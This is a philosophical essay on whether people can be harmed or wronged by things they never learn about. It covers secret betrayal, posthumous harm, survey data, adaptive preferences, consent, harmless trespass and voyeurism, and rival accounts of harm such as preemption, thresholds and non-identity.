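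In a later version of his paper, Nagel gave an argument that doesn't rely on the strength of anyone's intuition. He wrote that people are unhappy to discover a betrayal because it is bad to be betrayed, and that hedonists have this the wrong way round. The hedonist can answer that people are also upset to learn of things that did them no harm. A football supporter is miserable when she hears that her team lost yesterday because she wanted it to win, yet few would say that the defeat had been making her life worse overnight. The betrayed man's distress might likewise show only that he wanted loyal friends. A desire theorist would say that this is why the betrayal was bad for him, but would then have to say whether the defeat was also bad for the supporter.

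Weijers also thinks Kagan's comparison is unfair. Someone who is 95% sure that only experiences matter should still prefer the life without deception, because she loses nothing by choosing it and she gains if other things matter too. Her choice shows some doubt about hedonism, which any reasonable person has. Weijers calls this the freebie problem, and suggests that a fair test should make people give up some happiness to avoid the deception.

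In Weijers's own version, an atheist called Jenny loves discussing the case against religion with her husband, Fred. Fred secretly becomes a believer but keeps up the conversations for her sake. His new faith makes him a more attentive husband, which makes Jenny happier, and she never finds out. A second Jenny is not deceived, but her marriage is somewhat less happy. Weijers asks which of them has the better life. Choosing the first Jenny implies that extra happiness can outweigh a well-meant deception. Many opponents of hedonism would agree, since they think happiness is one good among several. To support hedonism, people would have to choose the deceived life however small the gain in happiness and however cruel the deception.

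### The stranger on the train

Desire theories imply, as expected, that an undiscovered betrayal is bad for the person betrayed, because on these theories facts that a person never learns can affect how well their life goes. The difficulty is to avoid including too many such facts. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit imagines talking to a stranger on a train. She tells him about her ambitions and her fears of failing, and by the end of the journey he strongly wants her to succeed. They never meet again. If she succeeds years later, one of his desires is satisfied, although he doesn't know it and may have forgotten her. It is very hard to believe that her success makes his life any better.

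The scope problem is the question of which desires bear on a person's own welfare. If all of them do, the rounding scheme is bad for its million customers and for everyone else who wants financial firms to be honest, including people who have never heard of the firm. The life of someone who cares about many distant causes would go better or worse because of events she knew nothing about.

A desire theorist could count only those desires whose satisfaction or frustration a person becomes aware of. This would exclude the case of the stranger on the train, but it would also exclude the secret betrayal, because the deceived businessman never learns that his desire for real friends was frustrated. The theory would then face the same problem as hedonism in his case and lose its main advantage.

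A better restriction, which Parfit also discusses, is to count only desires about one's own life. The betrayed man's desire that his own friends be loyal counts, as does the customer's wish that nobody take her money, but Parfit's desire about the stranger and a bystander's wish that firms be honest don't. These verdicts are sensible, and none of them depends on anyone finding out.

It isn't always clear, though, which desires are about one's own life. Parfit considers a parent in exile who will never hear from his children again. Under the restricted theory, if an avalanche kills one of them, this may not be bad for him, because his wish that his children live is about them. But if their lives go wrong because of how he raised them, the theory does count this as bad for him, because he wanted to be a good parent. The distinction makes some sense, but few parents would separate their own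 good from their children's in this way.

The restriction also doesn't settle how much a frustrated desire should count. The customer may feel strongly that nobody should steal from her but hardly care about a cent. A desire theorist who goes by the strength of the customer's general wish will think the firm has significantly harmed her, while one who goes by how much she wants that particular cent will think the harm is trivial.

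### After death

The dead are the extreme case of people who never find out. White would prevent a living man from learning of a betrayal, but the man would still exist and have a life that the betrayal could spoil. This difference is decisive under what McMahan calls the Existence Requirement, which holds that a person can suffer a misfortune only if he exists when it occurs. Epicurus argued on similar grounds that death is nothing to us, since we are never present when it is.

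An early death and a broken promise to a dead man raise different problems. Even a hedonist can say that dying young was bad for someone if his life contained less pleasure than it would otherwise have done. But nothing that happens after his death can change how much pleasure his life contained, so a hedonist has to say that his welfare is unaffected if an executor ignores his will.

Nagel disagrees. He thinks that breaking a deathbed promise injures the dead man, and he suggests that time can sometimes be regarded as "just another type of distance." On his view, a man's friends can betray him after his death just as they can in a city he has never visited. The victim is the man who was once alive and hoped that people would keep their word, so Nagel's account does not rest on the onlooker's sympathy with a corpse that Adam Smith described.

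*Death does not harm the one who dies* describes Jed, a scientist who spends his life trying to prove that there was once life on Mars and dies just before the mission that will settle the question. A desire theorist may say that the result affects how well his life went. An objective-list theorist who values achievement may agree, since the result decides whether his life's work succeeded. The paper rejects both answers because it accepts hedonism and holds that only someone who exists can have interests. But Jed did have interests when he chose his career, so the disagreement is about whether later events can affect those interests. Anyone who thinks they can must accept that how well Jed's life went was still unsettled when he died.

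### What survey participants think

Philosophers often appeal to what "most people" would say, so they and psychologists have begun to ask people directly. In studies that Markus Kneer and Daniel Haybron published in 2019, participants read about a man who feels cheerful and satisfied because he doesn't know that his family and friends despise him. Participants rated him before and after they learned of the deception. Bronsteen and colleagues report that his state of mind dominated the ratings, whichever words the researchers used. But the deception affected the ratings more when participants judged whether he was "doing well" or had a "good life" or an "enviable life" than when they judged whether he was "happy."

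*The Folk Concept of Happiness, Revisited* describes an earlier survey by Haybron in which people said that a badly deluded man was happy but lacked well-being. These results suggest that people distinguish how someone feels from how well his life is going, and that facts he doesn't know about affect their view of how well it is going.

"Good life" may be a misleading phrase for measuring welfare. In *The Folk Concept of the Good Life*, 283 people compared pairs of equally contented characters, such as a slave-owning planter and a doctor. Most thought the immoral character was just as happy and doing just as well, but that his life was less good. People evidently use "good life" to mean more than welfare, so the ratings for "doing well" are better evidence that people think an undiscovered betrayal is bad for its victim.

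Two more experiments by Kneer and Haybron combined good or bad circumstances with good or bad states of mind. Circumstances had a sizeable effect on people's ratings, but states of mind had a much larger one.

Bronsteen and colleagues ran two studies that also tested desire satisfaction. In the first, 1,253 people each read one story about a man called Richard, who was a painter, an investor or a footballer. The researchers varied how happy he was, how much he achieved or whether he had wanted that career, and tried to hold the other two constant. Participants rated how well his life went for him, from 1 to 7.

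| What the story varied | Low | Neutral | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 3.86 | 5.77 | 6.68 |
| Achievement | 5.42 | 5.95 | 6.71 |
| Whether he got the career he wanted | 5.59 | 5.56 | 6.55 |

Going from low to high raised the average by 2.8 points for happiness, 1.3 for achievement and about 1 for getting the career he wanted.

The second study set happiness against getting what one wants and against success. Each of 1,128 people read about a character such as Jenny. In one version she teaches ballet happily in a small town but longs to be a star in Paris. In the other she is a star in Paris, as she always wanted, and is miserable. Happy characters who lacked what they wanted averaged 5.57, and unhappy ones who had it averaged 3.71. Happy but unsuccessful characters averaged 5.02, and successful but unhappy ones averaged 3.89.

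Part of this gap may come from how the researchers wrote the stories. Jenny's misery lasts from morning to night, and it is hard to say how much failure would be equally bad. Bronsteen and colleagues acknowledge this and put more weight on a further analysis based on participants' ratings of how happy, successful and satisfied each character was. Perceived happiness predicted the rating of the character's life better than perceived success or satisfaction did.

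These two studies are good evidence against the idea that people care only about feelings, or only about getting what they want. They are weaker evidence about secret betrayal, because Richard and Jenny know how their careers turned out. Someone who thinks success improves a life only if the person knows about it could give the same answers. Only the stories about deceived men test whether people think facts a person never learns can affect how well his life goes.

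Philosophers' views differ from the public's. In the 2020 survey, which let them accept more than one theory, 53% accepted an objective list, 19% desire satisfaction and 13% hedonism. Training may have changed their intuitions, or they may share the public's and have found reasons to overrule them. Some may also have taken "hedonism" to mean that only pleasure matters, a view that most of the people who read about Richard and Jenny would probably have rejected too.

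## Does it matter that the affected person does not object?

How strongly silence suggests permission depends on the reason for it. If the payments firm announced its rounding rule and no customer complained, the managers might take the silence as permission. But people may say nothing because they don't know what is happening, have no means of speaking, or would find complaining too difficult or risky. Others have come to accept how they are treated without ever agreeing to it, and some have agreed.

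### What silence is evidence of

A person's silence suggests that she doesn't mind something only if she would probably have spoken up had she minded. Suppose a manager asks a junior employee to stay late every Friday, and she says nothing. If the manager initially thinks there is a 50% chance that she minds, and she would complain only if she minded, Bayes' rule gives the chance that she minds despite her silence.

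| Her situation | Chance she would complain if she minded | Chance she minds, given her silence |
|---|---|---|
| She can complain safely | 80% | 17% |
| She fears for her job | 5% | 49% |
| She has no way to complain | 0% | 50% |

If an employee is afraid to complain, her silence is almost worthless as evidence that she doesn't mind, and if she can't complain at all, her manager can learn nothing from it. The same is true of people who have never heard of the act that affects them, and mostly true of babies and animals. A hen can struggle when somebody grabs her, but she can't object to a farming policy.

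A complaint can also be safe to make but not worth making. If a customer values her time at $20 an hour, ten minutes on hold costs her $3.33 to recover one cent. A million customers could all read the firm's notice, resent it and do nothing. Silence is somewhat more informative when there are many customers. If all million were resentful and each had even a 1 in 100,000 chance of complaining, the firm should expect ten complaints, so hearing none would suggest that many customers didn't mind. But if the firm hides the rounding, nobody has any chance of complaining about it, so silence from a million customers is no better evidence than silence from one.

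Someone who has come to accept her treatment doesn't mind it, so her silence accurately reflects her attitude, but that attitude may not show that the treatment is all right. Consent is different because it can change what other people are allowed to do. Enoch (2020), in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, discusses a much-quoted sentence by the legal philosopher Heidi Hurd that says consent can turn a theft into a gift. When a customer gives the firm her cent, her agreement is the reason the firm may take it, not merely evidence that it may.

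### The fox who didn't want the grapes

In La Fontaine's fable, a starving fox sees ripe grapes, can't reach them, and declares that they are too green. Elster uses the fable in *Sour grapes* (2016), a chapter first published in 1983, to attack the idea that society should judge its arrangements by how well they satisfy people's wants. On that view, keeping the fox from the grapes does him no harm, since he thinks they are sour. But he thinks so only because he is sure he can't have them, so his opinion can hardly justify keeping them from him.

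Elster calls these adaptive preferences. He distinguishes them from wants that people deliberately change, as when someone trains himself to live on less. In one of the chapter's epigraphs, the economist Serge-Christophe Kolm suggests that the fox would have been a good Buddhist if he had seen through his desire instead of deceiving himself about the grapes.

Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum applied the idea to poverty. Sen cited a 1944 survey near Calcutta, the year after the Bengal famine began, in which nearly half of the widowers called their health poor or indifferent, but only 2.5% of the widows did. He doubted that the widows were healthier, and they may have expected less. A self-report of health is not quite a preference, but a government that sent doctors where people complained would have sent them to the widowers.

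In *Women and Human Development* (2000), Nussbaum describes Jayamma, who carried bricks at a kiln in Kerala. She earned less than the men and, unlike them, had no prospect of promotion, but she did not think of this as a wrong. Measuring her satisfaction would therefore not reveal the unfairness. Nussbaum and Sen would instead ask what people are able to do and be, such as whether they can stay healthy or earn a living on equal terms.

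Thomas Hill's "Servility and Self-Respect" (1973) gives an example that does not depend on poverty. His Deferential Wife wears what her husband likes, entertains his friends and moves wherever he wants to live. She has few wishes of her own and counts them as less important than his. She is happy and proud to serve him, and says that nobody is violating her rights. Hill thinks the trouble lies in her failure to understand that she is her husband's equal, not in her chores, which a woman who understood this might also choose to do. That failure also casts doubt on her consent, since it is hard to see how she could waive a right that she doesn't know she has.

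The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* lists excessive deference and adaptive preferences among the hard cases for theories of autonomy, or self-government. Nobody holds the Deferential Wife by force, yet many readers feel that she isn't running her own life.

### Who may say that someone has adapted?

Telling a woman that she only thinks she is content is serious, and the claim may be false. *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, summarises and criticises Serene Khader's 2011 book on the subject, which describes three mistakes that outsiders make.

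Observers may mistake a choice for a preference. A woman who accepts a dangerous job may dislike it intensely but have nothing better on offer, and she was choosing only among the options she had. Observers may also overlook a trade-off that somebody has forced on her. In Khader's example, a wife who has sex without a condom, despite the risk of HIV, may be protecting her income and physical safety from an angry husband, and may know exactly what she is risking. Or observers may mistake an unfamiliar way of living well for deprivation.

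*Adaptive Preferences*, a survey of lay opinion about a woman who endures domestic violence, found that people often attributed adaptive attitudes to her. If Khader is right, some of them may have mistaken a lack of alternatives for adaptation.

Khader accepts that outsiders may question some preferences. She counts a preference as adaptive if it is inconsistent with basic flourishing, the person formed it in conditions that don't favour flourishing, and the person might be persuaded to change it after examining it and experiencing something better. Someone can have such a preference without being irrational or unaware of what she is doing. Khader also argues that deprived people stop wanting only some of the things that are good for them, so a woman who puts up with one injustice may be quietly resisting another. Khader recommends that aid workers decide with the women concerned what would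 improve their lives.

The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews finds the three mistakes illuminating but rejects the argument about autonomy. Khader argues that treating these women as lacking autonomy would be disrespectful or ineffective, and the reviewer replies that this doesn't show they have it. The reviewer also asks why anyone should call a preference adaptive when the only problem is the options available. That objection seems right about the wife who risks HIV, but less convincing about Jayamma, who didn't think the men's higher pay was unfair.

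Khader's worry about disrespect is also practical. She argues in *The Feminist Case Against Relational Autonomy* (2020) that if autonomy requires decent social conditions, oppressed people automatically lack it, and others may then feel entitled to overrule them for their own good. This would take decisions away from the people who already have the least power.

Philosophers have proposed several ways to tell an adaptation from a considered choice. They give conflicting results when applied to Jayamma and to a footballer who wrecks his knee and gradually comes to prefer coaching.

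Elster judges a preference by how it arose. The footballer's new preference is therefore suspect if his love of the game faded without his noticing because he could no longer play, which seems harsh. Bruckner, in *In defense of adaptive preferences* (2009), argues that many such preferences are fully rational and that the test should be the person's own appraisal of them. The footballer passes if he looks at his new life and stands by it. Unfortunately, the Deferential Wife would probably pass too. Under Khader's definition, the footballer's preference is not suspect, because he is flourishing, and Jayamma's is suspect only if her low pay keeps her from a minimally good life.

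Enoch argues that a preference can fail to be a person's own if injustice played the wrong sort of part in producing it. This casts doubt on the preferences of Jayamma, whose expectations were shaped by discrimination, but not on those of the coach, who lost football through bad luck. Enoch's account gives the most plausible verdicts on both cases, but people who disagree about justice will disagree about whose preferences to trust.

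It would help to change the conditions and then ask again. If the kiln paid Jayamma the same as the men, would she want to go back to earning less? Her answer would be useful but not neutral, because people adapt to good conditions too.

### The intruder who leaves no trace

Adaptation probably does little to explain why customers don't object to a missing cent, although people who have paid small unexplained charges all their lives may assume that banks just do this. A more direct question about the rounding scheme is whether the firm can wrong customers who have lost nothing they care about.

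John Stuart Mill held that the state may restrict a person's freedom only to prevent harm to others. Ripstein (2006) argues in *Beyond the Harm Principle* that this principle misses a familiar class of wrongs. He imagines letting himself into your home while you are out and taking a nap in your bed. He puts his own sheets over yours and leaves everything as he found it. You are no worse off, but you would still have every right to object.

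Ripstein would replace Mill's principle with one of sovereignty, under which each person is entitled to decide how to use her body and belongings, and others may not use them for purposes she hasn't accepted. The intruder used your bed for his nap, a purpose you hadn't accepted. US trespass law is largely consistent with this view. According to the American Bar Association's *Elements of Trespass Claim*, someone who deliberately enters another's property is typically liable even if he causes no harm, and may be liable even if he mistakenly believed he had a right to enter.

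In *Sovereignty and Consent* (2023), a chapter of his book *Enforcing Morality*, Steven Wall accepts that harmless trespass is a problem for the harm principle but denies that a sovereignty principle can fully replace it. He thinks the two principles complement each other and that neither has priority. That seems the safer position, if only because newborn babies and hens can be hurt even though they have no plans for others to respect.

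An undetected voyeur raises the same issue without trespassing in anyone's home. Gay Talese's *The Voyeur's Motel* describes Gerald Foos, who owned a motel near Denver and reportedly spent decades secretly watching his guests. Boonin (2017) notes that Foos repeatedly called this "harmless" because the guests were unaware of it, and asks whether a peeping Tom who is never discovered harms his victims.

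### Why might an undiscovered voyeur be wrong?

One explanation of why it is wrong to spy on a guest undressing is that it violates her right to control who sees her. Another is that spying tends to cause harm, because victims sometimes find out. A third is that it frustrates her wish that nobody watch her undress, whether or not she ever knows. To separate these explanations, suppose that a guardian like White, from Fischer's story about the secret betrayal, would prevent any discovery. Then suppose that the guest wouldn't have minded anyway.

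| Explanation | Undiscovered, but someone could find out | Discovery is impossible | Discovery is impossible and she would not mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violated right | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong, unless she consented |
| Expected harm of this act | Wrong | Not wrong | Not wrong |
| Frustrated desire | Wrong | Wrong | Not wrong |

Expected harm works well in real life. If one guest in a thousand would find out, and the discovery would be as bad for her as losing $5,000, then the expected harm to each guest is equivalent to losing $5. Foos's case shows how unreliable secrecy is, since his own account of his spying ended up in a book. But once White is on guard, the expected harm is zero.

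A defender can answer that the rule should cover the whole type of act, because people who feel certain that nobody will catch them are often wrong. That is an excellent reason for a law without exceptions, but it poorly explains what the voyeur did to this guest, whom he put at no risk.

Doyle accepts the consequence in *Privacy and perfect voyeurism* (2009), arguing that nobody has shown perfect voyeurism to be wrong, although voyeurism that is discovered can do grave harm and to that extent deserves severe punishment. He grants that the intuition that perfect voyeurism is wrong is hard to shake. The intuition may be a habit formed on ordinary cases, as hedonists say of our reaction to secret betrayals, but that reply is harder to accept here because it means telling the guest that she has nothing to complain of.

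The guest's desire remains frustrated even after White's intervention. For people who accept a desire theory of welfare, this explains why the spying was bad for her. But people often frustrate each other's desires without wronging anyone. An author may badly want her ex-husband not to read her published memoir, but he doesn't wrong her by reading it. The obvious explanation for the difference is that the guest had a right to what she wanted.

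The right to privacy itself still needs a defence. In *The Impossibility of a Moral Right to Privacy*, Persson and Savulescu (2022) deny that there is any such right, though they say one could accept their argument and still believe in other moral rights. They distinguish acquiring information from how it is acquired and how it is used. One could therefore condemn Foos for his means, since he spied on guests in rooms they had paid for. It would be harder to condemn a man watching through a telescope from across the street, since he touches nothing that belongs to anyone else.

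Very small intrusions are also a problem for theories of rights. The philosopher David Sobel calls this the Problem of Trivial Infringements. If property rights are as strict as their strongest defenders say, then kicking up dust that drifts onto a neighbour's land is a serious violation, and so is nearly all pollution. A theory that counts the firm's one-cent infringement as wrong should still permit people to drive.

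The best answer is to treat some rights as weightier than others, and to consider what someone did as well as how much harm it caused. A driver raises dust as a side effect of going somewhere, and she would be just as happy if it landed on nobody. The firm's rounding scheme makes money only by taking it from the customers. This explains why the rounding is worse than the dust, though it doesn't make taking a cent a serious wrong.

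### What makes consent valid?

If the violated right best explains why the act is wrong, whether the customers agreed matters more than whether they mind. Most accounts of valid consent require that a person be informed, competent and free to refuse.

The customer has to know how much the firm will take, how often, and that she may say no. If the rule is on page 30 of the terms and the firm knows that hardly anyone reads that far, her click is weak evidence that she agreed to it. She must also be able to understand the decision, which rules out a small child and may rule out someone with advanced dementia. And she must be able to refuse without losing anything she is entitled to. She is still free to decline if the firm offers her a dollar to accept the rounding, but not if it threatens to freeze her account.

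Even valid consent has limits. An old legal maxim, *volenti non fit injuria*, holds that people are not harmed or wronged by what they consent to, but *Sovereignty and Consent* argues that it has exceptions. The claim about harm is easier to doubt, since a boxer who agrees to a fight can still be injured. Mill gave a famous exception to the claim about wronging when he denied that a person could validly sell himself into slavery.

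Hypothetical consent is what a person would have agreed to if asked. Doctors rely on it when they operate on an unconscious stranger, and it is hard to fault them. But Ronald Dworkin said that a hypothetical contract "is no contract at all." Suppose he would have sold you a painting for $100 on Monday because he didn't know its value. On Tuesday he learns that it is worth far more. You can't demand it for $100 on Wednesday just because he would have accepted that price on Monday.

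A person who actually consents exercises her authority over what is hers, while hypothetical consent is only a prediction about how she would exercise it. Enoch distinguishes two things that people value under the name of autonomy: having the final say and living by one's own deepest commitments. A prediction can help with the second. For example, a surgeon who knows that an unconscious patient is a devout Jehovah's Witness has good reason to withhold a blood transfusion. But no prediction gives a person the final say, so the case for relying on one is strongest when nobody can ask her.

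### The customer who would not mind

Suppose the firm confesses to taking a cent from a customer, and she laughs and says it can keep the money. She has now given the cent away, and she may also have forgiven the firm, but the firm still did not have her permission when it took the money. If she says she would have agreed beforehand, that is only hypothetical consent, and the firm could easily have obtained her actual consent by sending her a message.

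The customer's indifference makes the wrong smaller and removes most of the reason to compensate her. On the frustrated-desire view, it removes the wrong altogether, which is strange if the firm didn't know how she felt. If the same code took a cent from each of two customers, the firm would have wronged only the one who cared.

A bank that relies on its customers not objecting needs this to be true of all of them. If 99% of a million customers wouldn't mind, 10,000 would, and the bank can't tell which ones without asking. If it asked and only a few agreed, that wouldn't prove that the rest objected, since most people ignore messages from their bank. For the same reason, if it invited customers to opt out and only a few did, that wouldn't prove that the rest agreed, though the bank would like to count every unopened message as a yes.

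A rater who approves the scheme because she wouldn't miss a cent is guessing at what the customers would accept. She may guess correctly, but she can't consent for them because they never gave her that authority. A reward model trained on her answer doesn't distinguish her approval from the customers' agreement.

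## Can an act harm people if each loses almost nothing, or if they do not exist yet?

A firm that takes customers' money without asking may wrong them even if they wouldn't have minded. Whether it also harms them depends on what harm is, and most philosophers who write about that start from the counterfactual comparative account. As Thieme states it in *The Question-Centered Account of Harm and Benefit*, an act harms a person overall if and only if her lifetime welfare would have been higher had nobody performed it. Hanna (2015), in *Harm*, puts this in terms of possible worlds. An event harms her if she is better off in the world most like ours in which it doesn't happen. If her life is worth 50 as things are and would have been worth 53 without the event, the event harmed her, and a natural measure of the harm is 3.

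The word "overall" allows for mixed effects. A vaccination hurts a child for a moment but prevents an illness, so it harms her in one respect and benefits her overall.

The definition does not require the victim to know what happened, so it covers the job applicant who never hears of the spiteful reference, if her life would have gone better with the job. It also does not specify what welfare is, so hedonists and desire theorists can both accept it.

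It sets no minimum either. Hanna thinks that losing a trivial benefit is a trivial harm, and Rabenberg (2015), in *Harm*, holds that a billionaire who loses a thousand dollars is harmed, though not severely. Hanna notes that a defender who dislikes these conclusions could add a minimum. But a minimum would be easy to exploit. If the minimum were a dollar per customer, the payments firm could take 99 cents from each of a million people and collect $990,000 without counting as harming anyone.

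### When the alternative was worse

In an example from Thieme, Jill punches Jack, a rising film star, so viciously that she disfigures him and ruins his career. She could easily have left him alone, but if she hadn't punched him, she would have shot him dead. Suppose Jack's life is worth 100 if she leaves him alone, 40 if she punches him and 0 if she shoots him. On the counterfactual comparative account, the punch benefits him by 40, because his life would otherwise have been worth 0.

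Philosophers call this the preemption problem, in which a bad event counts as harmless, or even beneficial, because it prevented a worse one. The payments firm could use the same excuse if its managers would otherwise have charged every customer a dollar, because the rounding would then leave each customer 99 cents better off.

Immerman, in *The Worse Than Nothing Account of Harm and the Preemption Problem*, proposes instead that you harm someone if you leave him worse off than if you had done nothing. Jack would have had a life worth 100 if Jill had done nothing, so she harmed him. Unlike the original account, Immerman's also doesn't imply that I harm a sad friend by cheering her up with kind words when I would otherwise have bought her a meal she would have enjoyed more. But doing nothing can be a poor standard. A nurse who gives a patient half the medicine he was due leaves him better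 off than if she had done nothing, so the account implies that she didn't harm him.

Thieme keeps the original comparison but applies it to broader descriptions of what the agent did. Thieme first sorts the possible outcomes into two groups, according to whether the person fares more like he does in the best outcome or the worst. After the punch, Jack fares more like he would if he were shot than if he were left alone, so the groups are "left alone" and "punched or shot". Thieme then compares the groups. Jack would have been better off if Jill had neither punched nor shot him, so the punch harmed him.

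This works well for Jack, but it has trouble with small losses. In another of Thieme's cases, Claire, a fund manager, makes an investment that loses her a little money, when she could have kept her money where it was or made either of two ruinous investments. Her slight loss is much closer to the best outcome than to the worst, so Thieme concludes that the investment benefits her overall. By the same reasoning, if the payments firm could also have emptied its customers' accounts, taking one cent from each would benefit them. A wrongdoer could then excuse a small theft by pointing to a large one he never intended to commit.

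### Worse than before, or simply badly off

Rival accounts drop the comparison with what would otherwise have happened. On the temporal account, a person suffers harm if she is worse off than she was before. On the non-comparative account, she suffers harm if she is badly off, however well off she was before. *A Hybrid Account of Harm* (Unruh, 2022) combines the two, so that a person suffers harm if she is in a bad state, such as pain, or if her well-being is lower than it was. The table applies these accounts to four people. The first three come from Unruh, and the fourth is the job applicant, assuming her life goes on pleasantly without the job.

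| | Counterfactual | Temporal | Non-comparative | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A man whose broken nose someone else would have broken anyway | No harm | Harm | Harm | Harm |
| A patient born with a painful condition that no event could have prevented | No harm | No harm | Harm | Harm |
| A brilliant professor who loses a few IQ points to a drug | Harm | Harm | No harm | Harm |
| A contented applicant who lost a job to a spiteful letter | Harm | No harm | No harm | No harm |

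The hybrid account does best on the first three. Its verdict on the applicant follows from Unruh's view that merely failing to receive a benefit isn't a harm. That view is attractive in a much-discussed case from Ben Bradley, in which Batman buys golf clubs for Robin and then decides to keep them. Few people would say that Batman harmed Robin, though Hanna would say he did so slightly if he would otherwise have handed them over. The view is much less attractive when somebody lies to keep a woman out of a job.

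Unruh also distinguishes suffering harm from doing harm. If a doctor slows a dying patient's decline, the patient is still worse off than before, but the doctor hasn't harmed him. The hybrid account describes the patient's condition, not who is responsible for it. Unruh suggests that the counterfactual account is appealing largely because of our intuitions about responsibility. We may therefore still need a counterfactual to tell whether the firm's rounding rule harms people, and not just whether they are in a harmed state.

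Some non-comparative accounts also have difficulty with victims who are unaware. Seana Shiffrin defines harm as a condition that clashes with a person's will. Rabenberg objects that if I break your arm while you are unconscious and mend it before you wake, I have harmed you without any such clash. Shiffrin's defenders could answer that you would have objected if you could have. Rabenberg then imagines a man so depressed that he has no wishes, and breaking his arm surely harms him too.

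### A thousand harmless torturers

In the cases so far, each victim had one attacker. In *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit imagined a thousand torturers with one victim each. Each torturer turns a switch a thousand times. Each turn increases the victim's pain too slightly for him to notice, but by the end the pain is severe. Parfit then changed the method so that each torturer presses a button that turns every victim's switch once. The victims end up in the same severe pain, but no torturer has made anyone's pain noticeably worse.

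Like one of these torturers, the payments firm does almost nothing to each of many people. The difference is that nobody suffers much from one torturer's act unless 999 other torturers act too.

One answer is that imperceptible effects still count. Each torturer adds a thousandth of an agony to each of a thousand victims, which adds up to one whole agony, as much as he inflicted when he had a single victim. If no single turn of the switch made a victim's pain worse, the pain after a thousand turns would be no worse than at the start, yet the victims end up in agony. A feeling can change by less than a person can detect, which answers the objection that pain can't get worse without feeling worse. Someone may be unable to tell the first shade of paint on a card from the second, or the second from the third, and still see that the first and third differ.

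Parfit also suggested that an act may be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it harms nobody by itself. This explains why the torturers can't all be blameless, but it is less likely to persuade any one of them to stay away. If his button makes no difference to anyone, he can agree that the group does something terrible and still ask what his absence would achieve.

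### A small chance of a large effect

Shelly Kagan answered that question in "Do I Make a Difference?" (2011). Suppose a butcher orders chickens in crates of 25, and sends for a new crate after every 25 sales. Most customers have no effect on the order, but one in 25 triggers a whole crate. A customer who doesn't know where she is in the sequence has an expected effect of

1/25 × 25 = 1 chicken

The result is the same for any N, because a 1 in N chance of an effect of size N always has an expected effect of 1. In the torturers' case, suppose a victim notices his pain get worse only once in every hundred turns. A torturer then has a 1% chance of making each victim's pain noticeably worse. With a thousand victims who notice the change at different points, he should expect to noticeably worsen the pain of ten of them. If the chances are independent, the probability that no victim notices a change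 is about 1 in 23,000.

Losing a cent can also trigger a larger loss. If the rounding takes a cent from each of a million customers, and one in 100,000 is within a cent of a $35 overdraft fee, ten people will lose $35 each and notice it, even though the average loss per customer rises only from 1 cent to 1.035 cents.

Mark Budolfson objects that real supply chains have buffers, which can make the chance that one person's choice changes anything far smaller than 1 in N. Suppose a supermarket orders 1,000 chickens a week, throws away what it doesn't sell, and cuts its order by 100 only if sales fall below 800. If sales follow a bell curve with an average of 950 and a standard deviation of 25, the chance that one shopper's decision triggers the cut is about 1 in 4 billion, so her expected effect is about a forty-millionth of a chicken.

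Kagan's defenders have two good replies. First, the shopper probably doesn't know the supermarket's rule. If she thinks there is even a 1% chance that orders follow sales one for one, her expected effect is at least a hundredth of a chicken, about 400,000 times more. Second, if a thousand shoppers gave up chicken for good, the supermarket would eventually order a thousand fewer. Their average effect must therefore still be one chicken each, so if a buffer makes some shoppers matter less, it must make others matter more. But neither reply covers a shopper who knows she is nowhere near the threshold. Her expected effect is tiny, and Budolfson is right that Kagan's sum doesn't apply to her.

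Julia Nefsky, who replied to Kagan in the same year, doubts that every case has a threshold. Kagan had argued that it must, because a victim asked after every turn how he feels will answer differently at the end than at the beginning, so his answer must first change at some turn. Nefsky objects that his answer can change without any change in what he feels. He might switch from "bad" to "severe" at the 400th turn today and the 430th tomorrow. "Severe" is vague, much as "heap" is, and there may be no grain of sand that turns a pile into a heap. If so, no turn of the switch has a large effect, and no one has even a small chance of making the crucial turn.

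A defender of expected effects could accept that victims' reports are unreliable and look at the probability of each report. If the chance that a victim calls his pain severe rises from 0 to 100% over a thousand turns, each turn raises it by a tenth of a percentage point on average. One turn for each of a thousand victims therefore adds, on average, one person who calls his pain severe. Nefsky can reply that only the pain matters, not the reports of it. But if the pain grew from mild to severe without any jumps, it is hard to deny that each turn made it a little worse. This returns us to the view that imperceptible effects count, and on that view the torturer acts wrongly even if there is no threshold.

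### When the harm would have happened anyway

Sometimes a person can be certain that his contribution makes no difference. In another of Thieme's cases, Al Capone shoots the gangster Bugs Moran while stepping on the detonator of a bomb. The shot or the bomb alone would have killed Moran. Without the shot he would still have died, so the counterfactual comparative account implies that the shot didn't harm him. The same reasoning applies to the bomb. Philosophers call this overdetermination. It differs from Jack's case because both causes are present, whereas Jill never fired her gun.

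Suppose fifty factories poison a river and ten would have been enough to kill the fish. An owner who knows this knows that her own waste has no chance of changing whether the fish die, so appealing to its expected effects doesn't help here.

The idea that groups do harm is more useful. Parfit proposed that the group responsible is the smallest one whose members could have spared the victims by all acting differently, and Neil Feit has developed a similar account of how several events can together cause harm. On this view, the shot and the bomb together harm Moran. Counting only the smallest group excludes a man who happened to be dancing nearby. In the factory case, the fish would have survived only if at least 41 of the fifty factories had stopped, so many groups tie for smallest. Every factory belongs to some of these groups, which seems right. The idea is less useful in Jack's case, because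 the shooting never took place and so can't form a harmful group with the punch.

Thieme can say that Capone's shot harmed Moran, because Capone could have refrained from both attacks. This works only because one person controlled both. If two gunmen had acted independently, Moran would have died whatever either one did, and each shot would be neutral on Thieme's account, which so far covers only the options of a single agent.

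### People who exist only because of the policy

An act can harm someone who hasn't been born yet. In Parfit's example, someone leaves broken glass in a wood, and it cuts a child a hundred years later. If she would have existed anyway, she is worse off than she would have been without the glass, so the counterfactual comparative account counts her injury as a harm like any other.

It is harder to say whether an act harms people when it also affects who will exist. Suppose a government can conserve a resource or use it up, and people two centuries from now would have lives worth 80 if it conserves and 50 if it doesn't. The choice changes where people work, whom they meet and when they have children. A child conceived a month later comes from a different egg and sperm, so after two centuries the two policies may produce entirely different populations. If so, using up the resource leads to poorer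 lives that are still well worth living, but it doesn't make the people living them worse off, because they would not have existed otherwise.

This is the non-identity problem, which Justin Klocksiem's *A Defense of the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm* (2012) lists among five serious objections to the account.

David Boonin accepts the conclusion that such choices don't wrong the people they create, however implausible it seems. Most philosophers would rather find a fault in the argument.

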